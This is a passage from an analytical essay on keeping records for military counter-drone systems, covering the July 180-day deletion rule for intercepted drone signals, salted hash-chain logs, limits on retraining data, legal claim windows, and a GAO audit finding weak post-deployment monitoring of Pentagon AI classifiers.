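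Rohlfing's argument is persuasive for that kind of pattern. The limit harms an engagement record less because, by his own account, it does not cover radar returns, flight paths or other data that involve no intercepted communication. Camera images, the operator's decision and the times should be exempt for the same reason. He worries that cautious officials will delete everything on the same schedule anyway. A clear label on each field would help prevent this.

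Under the July rule, a drone's serial number and its pilot's location count as control communications if the police obtained them by interception. A screen recording that shows the pilot's position on a map may contain material that must be deleted after 180 days. The recorder should store the pilot's position as a separate layer, so that staff can delete it without losing the rest of the recording. It is less clear whether a probability that software calculated from an intercepted signal is also a record of the communication. Lawyers should settle that before the first deletion date.

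Staff can delete a radio recording without breaking the hash chain if the log holds only the recording's fingerprint and the recording itself is in a separate file. Someone could still guess a short item, such as a serial number, and test the guess against the fingerprint, so the software should mix a random number into the fingerprint calculation and delete that number along with the file.

The limit also affects retraining. When a drone turns out to pose no threat, the July rule requires police to purge its control signals as soon as practicable, well before 180 days. Engineers need those signals to train a radio classifier to recognise harmless traffic. Agencies may give manufacturers raw sensor data, with any communications content removed, for diagnostics, troubleshooting and performance validation, but the rule does not list retraining. Engineers may have to rely on radar and camera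 data, or on flights by pilots who have agreed to the recording.

Privacy is a good reason for these limits. *Army-Led Task Force Issues Guide on Counter-Drone Tech, Privacy Protections* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Colonel Scott Humr of the task force as saying that the military collects "only what is necessary to identify a potential threat". Most people whose signals a base intercepts will be hobbyists or workers, and a permanent record of where they stood and what they flew would be hard to justify.

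A commander who suspects a wrongful engagement should immediately request an extension under the exceptions to the 180-day limit and give the reason in writing. People generally have two years to present an injury or property claim to the federal government, so a radio recording could otherwise be deleted 18 months before the owner files one. A separate U.S. Code provision on the CIA's counter-drone powers already requires officials to create a record before the 180 days end if they want to keep such data longer.

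### Who would read the records

Even complete records will reveal a failing classifier only if someone examines them. The Government Accountability Office's audit of 14 October 2026 gives reason to doubt that anyone will, because three of ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI systems after deployment. KJZZ reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in an operational environment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Those 2021 principles encourage real-time monitoring, but they come from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

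The office that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. They recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and define its AI oversight body's duties more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Monitoring after deployment is compatible with that view because it need not delay fielding.

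The monitoring could be simple. Suppose a software update doubles a classifier's false alarms from 2 to 4 per cent of harmless tracks. In 1,000 harmless tracks, false alarms would rise from about 20 to about 40, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. A base that looked only at its engagements, perhaps three a month, could take years to notice the same decline. The dismissed alerts are therefore the most useful part of the log for detecting it, provided someone has checked what they really were.
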